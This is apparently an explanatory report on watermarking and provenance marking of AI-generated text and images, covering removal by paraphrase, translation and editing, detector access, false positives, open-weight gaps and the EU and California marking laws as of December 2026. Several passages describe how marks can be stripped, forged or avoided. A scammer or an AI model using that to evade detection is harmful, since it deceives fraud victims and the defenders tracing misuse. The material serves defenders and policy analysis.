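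Cruder edits weaken watermark detection less. *ByteMark* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.95 for SynthID-Text after deleting 15% of the words from marked passages or inserting random tokens amounting to 15%. It notes that such an AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold set on clean text.

Translation removes the watermark, according to the research that Nemecek and colleagues review. But if Claude translates the text, its output carries a new watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

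Editing damages a watermark more when the text is predictable, and textGrain seems to suffer more from this than some rivals. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated how much of the mark must survive human editing for any test to find it. In a 10,000-token text where each word choice carries about a tenth of the maximum possible uncertainty, their formulas imply that textGrain's mark must survive at roughly 10% of positions, compared with about 3% for Gumbel-max, another scheme. These figures are rough because the formulas ignore constant factors.

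Better engineering can't completely prevent watermark removal. An attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that leaves quality intact, according to a theoretical result that Nemecek and colleagues cite.

### Compared with an accidental fingerprint

An accidental fingerprint comes from patterns in a model's output, so it can disappear as soon as a new model is released, as it did for the detectors in the PNAS test with GPT-5. A company can use the same watermark for all its models because the watermark comes from a key.

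Anthropic may be using the same watermark key across several Claude models. Desyatirikov tested Claude in September and November 2026 without access to the key. The audit had the models write a 40-digit number and then pick one of four fruits, thousands of times, and measured how far the number's last digit shifted the pick. The shift was 57 percentage points on Claude Fable 5.1, which carries the watermark. On Claude Sonnet 5, it was 12 points in September, before Anthropic watermarked that model, and 47 points in November, afterward. The digits that favored a given fruit were also much the same for both models and for two other watermarked ones, as expected if the models share a key.

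This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Another marked model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no shift, while an unmarked open-weight model showed a shift as large as Fable's. An earlier published test found nothing on Fable in ten attempts. Outsiders can't reliably tell whether a model carries a watermark, so a defender has to rely on what the company says.

The second advantage is a lower risk of false positives, because human writing can drift toward a model's habits but has no reason to drift toward a watermark's secret key. The error rate still needs checking. Tamim and Khan's SynthID-Text setup flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts (5.4%) after a model without the watermark had paraphrased them.

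A watermark also survives instructions about style. The Russian-speaking operator who told Claude to drop the formatting habits of AI text would have removed part of the fingerprint. But Claude would still have chosen every word, so if its output had been watermarked, the watermark would have remained in the text.

Each company has its own key, though, and no shared detector exists. Running every company's detector on a text would add up their false positives, as with the 23 detectors in the PNAS test. Stricter thresholds would fix this, but they require longer texts.

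Few defenders can run even one AI company's detector. Anthropic's is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, police, news media and researchers, plus some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, 2026). Limited access keeps evaders from testing their drafts, but it also keeps most mail filters and bank fraud teams from using the detectors.

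A match also doesn't separate scams from honest messages that a model wrote, or show who sent them. Anthropic says its mark carries no information about the user, so police would still need the company's logs to find the account. They could use the match to work out which company to ask, and a keyed detector should identify the company more reliably than the style-based guesses that attributed a Chinese model's stories to Anthropic. The detector could still point to the wrong company, because a model trained on marked output can inherit traces of the mark, and a forger can imitate it.

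### Signed records for images and video

Images and videos can carry a provenance record, which describes how the file was made and with what tool. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A program that creates or edits an image writes a statement of what it did, signs it cryptographically and attaches it to the file. Other software can verify who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. Camera makers and photo editors use the same standard, so a record can also help show that a photograph is genuine.

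OpenAI has attached provenance records to its images since 2024, and later to videos from its Sora model. These records come off easily, since uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can break or remove them, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI therefore also puts a SynthID watermark into the pixels of its images, which survives more of these changes but carries less information about the file's history.

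A valid record is good evidence of where a file came from, but the lack of one is almost no evidence either way. Suppose 95% of the real photos on a platform and 90% of the AI-generated images have no record, because most cameras don't write one and most uploads remove it. Finding no record then multiplies the odds that an image is AI-generated by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which hardly changes them. So OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds no signal.

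Many image generators don't add provenance records. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures don't cover images from tools whose makers have little reason to adopt them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect them as AI-generated. This requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, under an amendment in force since July 27, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

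The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026, *Watermarking*). It sets no minimum detection rate, so a watermark that disappears when someone changes a quarter of the words may still comply if there is no feasible alternative. The duty also exempts "very short text", according to Information Age, and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets the cutoff for watermarking at 200 tokens.

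The Act also requires whoever publishes AI-generated content on matters of public interest to label it, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’*.

California's AI Transparency Act became operative on the same day, August 2. It covers publicly accessible systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Their makers must offer a free detection tool, put a hidden disclosure into the images, video and audio their systems create, and let users add a visible one. The law defines generative AI to include systems that write text, but it requires nothing for text because legislators removed the word from the sections that impose duties, LexBlog reports. In August, lawmakers were already considering further changes, according to TechInformed.

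### Do these duties reach deliberate misusers?

Watermarks and provenance records help detect misuse by careless adversaries. Sputnik Africa published Claude's output word for word. Had the model watermarked its output, a journalist with access to the detector could have confirmed the source. Watermarks work well on long, unedited articles.

The law puts the marking duty on providers, and a scammer can go around them. Providers' terms of service must forbid users to remove the marks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, but that won't deter someone who is already committing fraud. Text-message scams are mostly shorter than 200 tokens. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only for users in the EU, so the scam networks it described in Cambodia would have received unmarked text.

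Open-weight models are the largest gap in watermarking. The software that picks each word also adds the watermark, and people who run a model on their own computers control that software, so they can turn the watermark off. California will address part of this gap from January 1, 2027, by barring platforms that host AI systems from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required disclosures, according to CalMatters. But those disclosures apply to images, video and audio, and the ban won't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

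The losses from these gaps multiply. If half of AI-written scams came from a marked service, half of those were long enough to test, and half of those went out unedited, a defender with access to every company's detector would catch 10% of the scams at OpenAI's 80% detection rate. The three halves are guesses, and no provider has published figures that could replace them.
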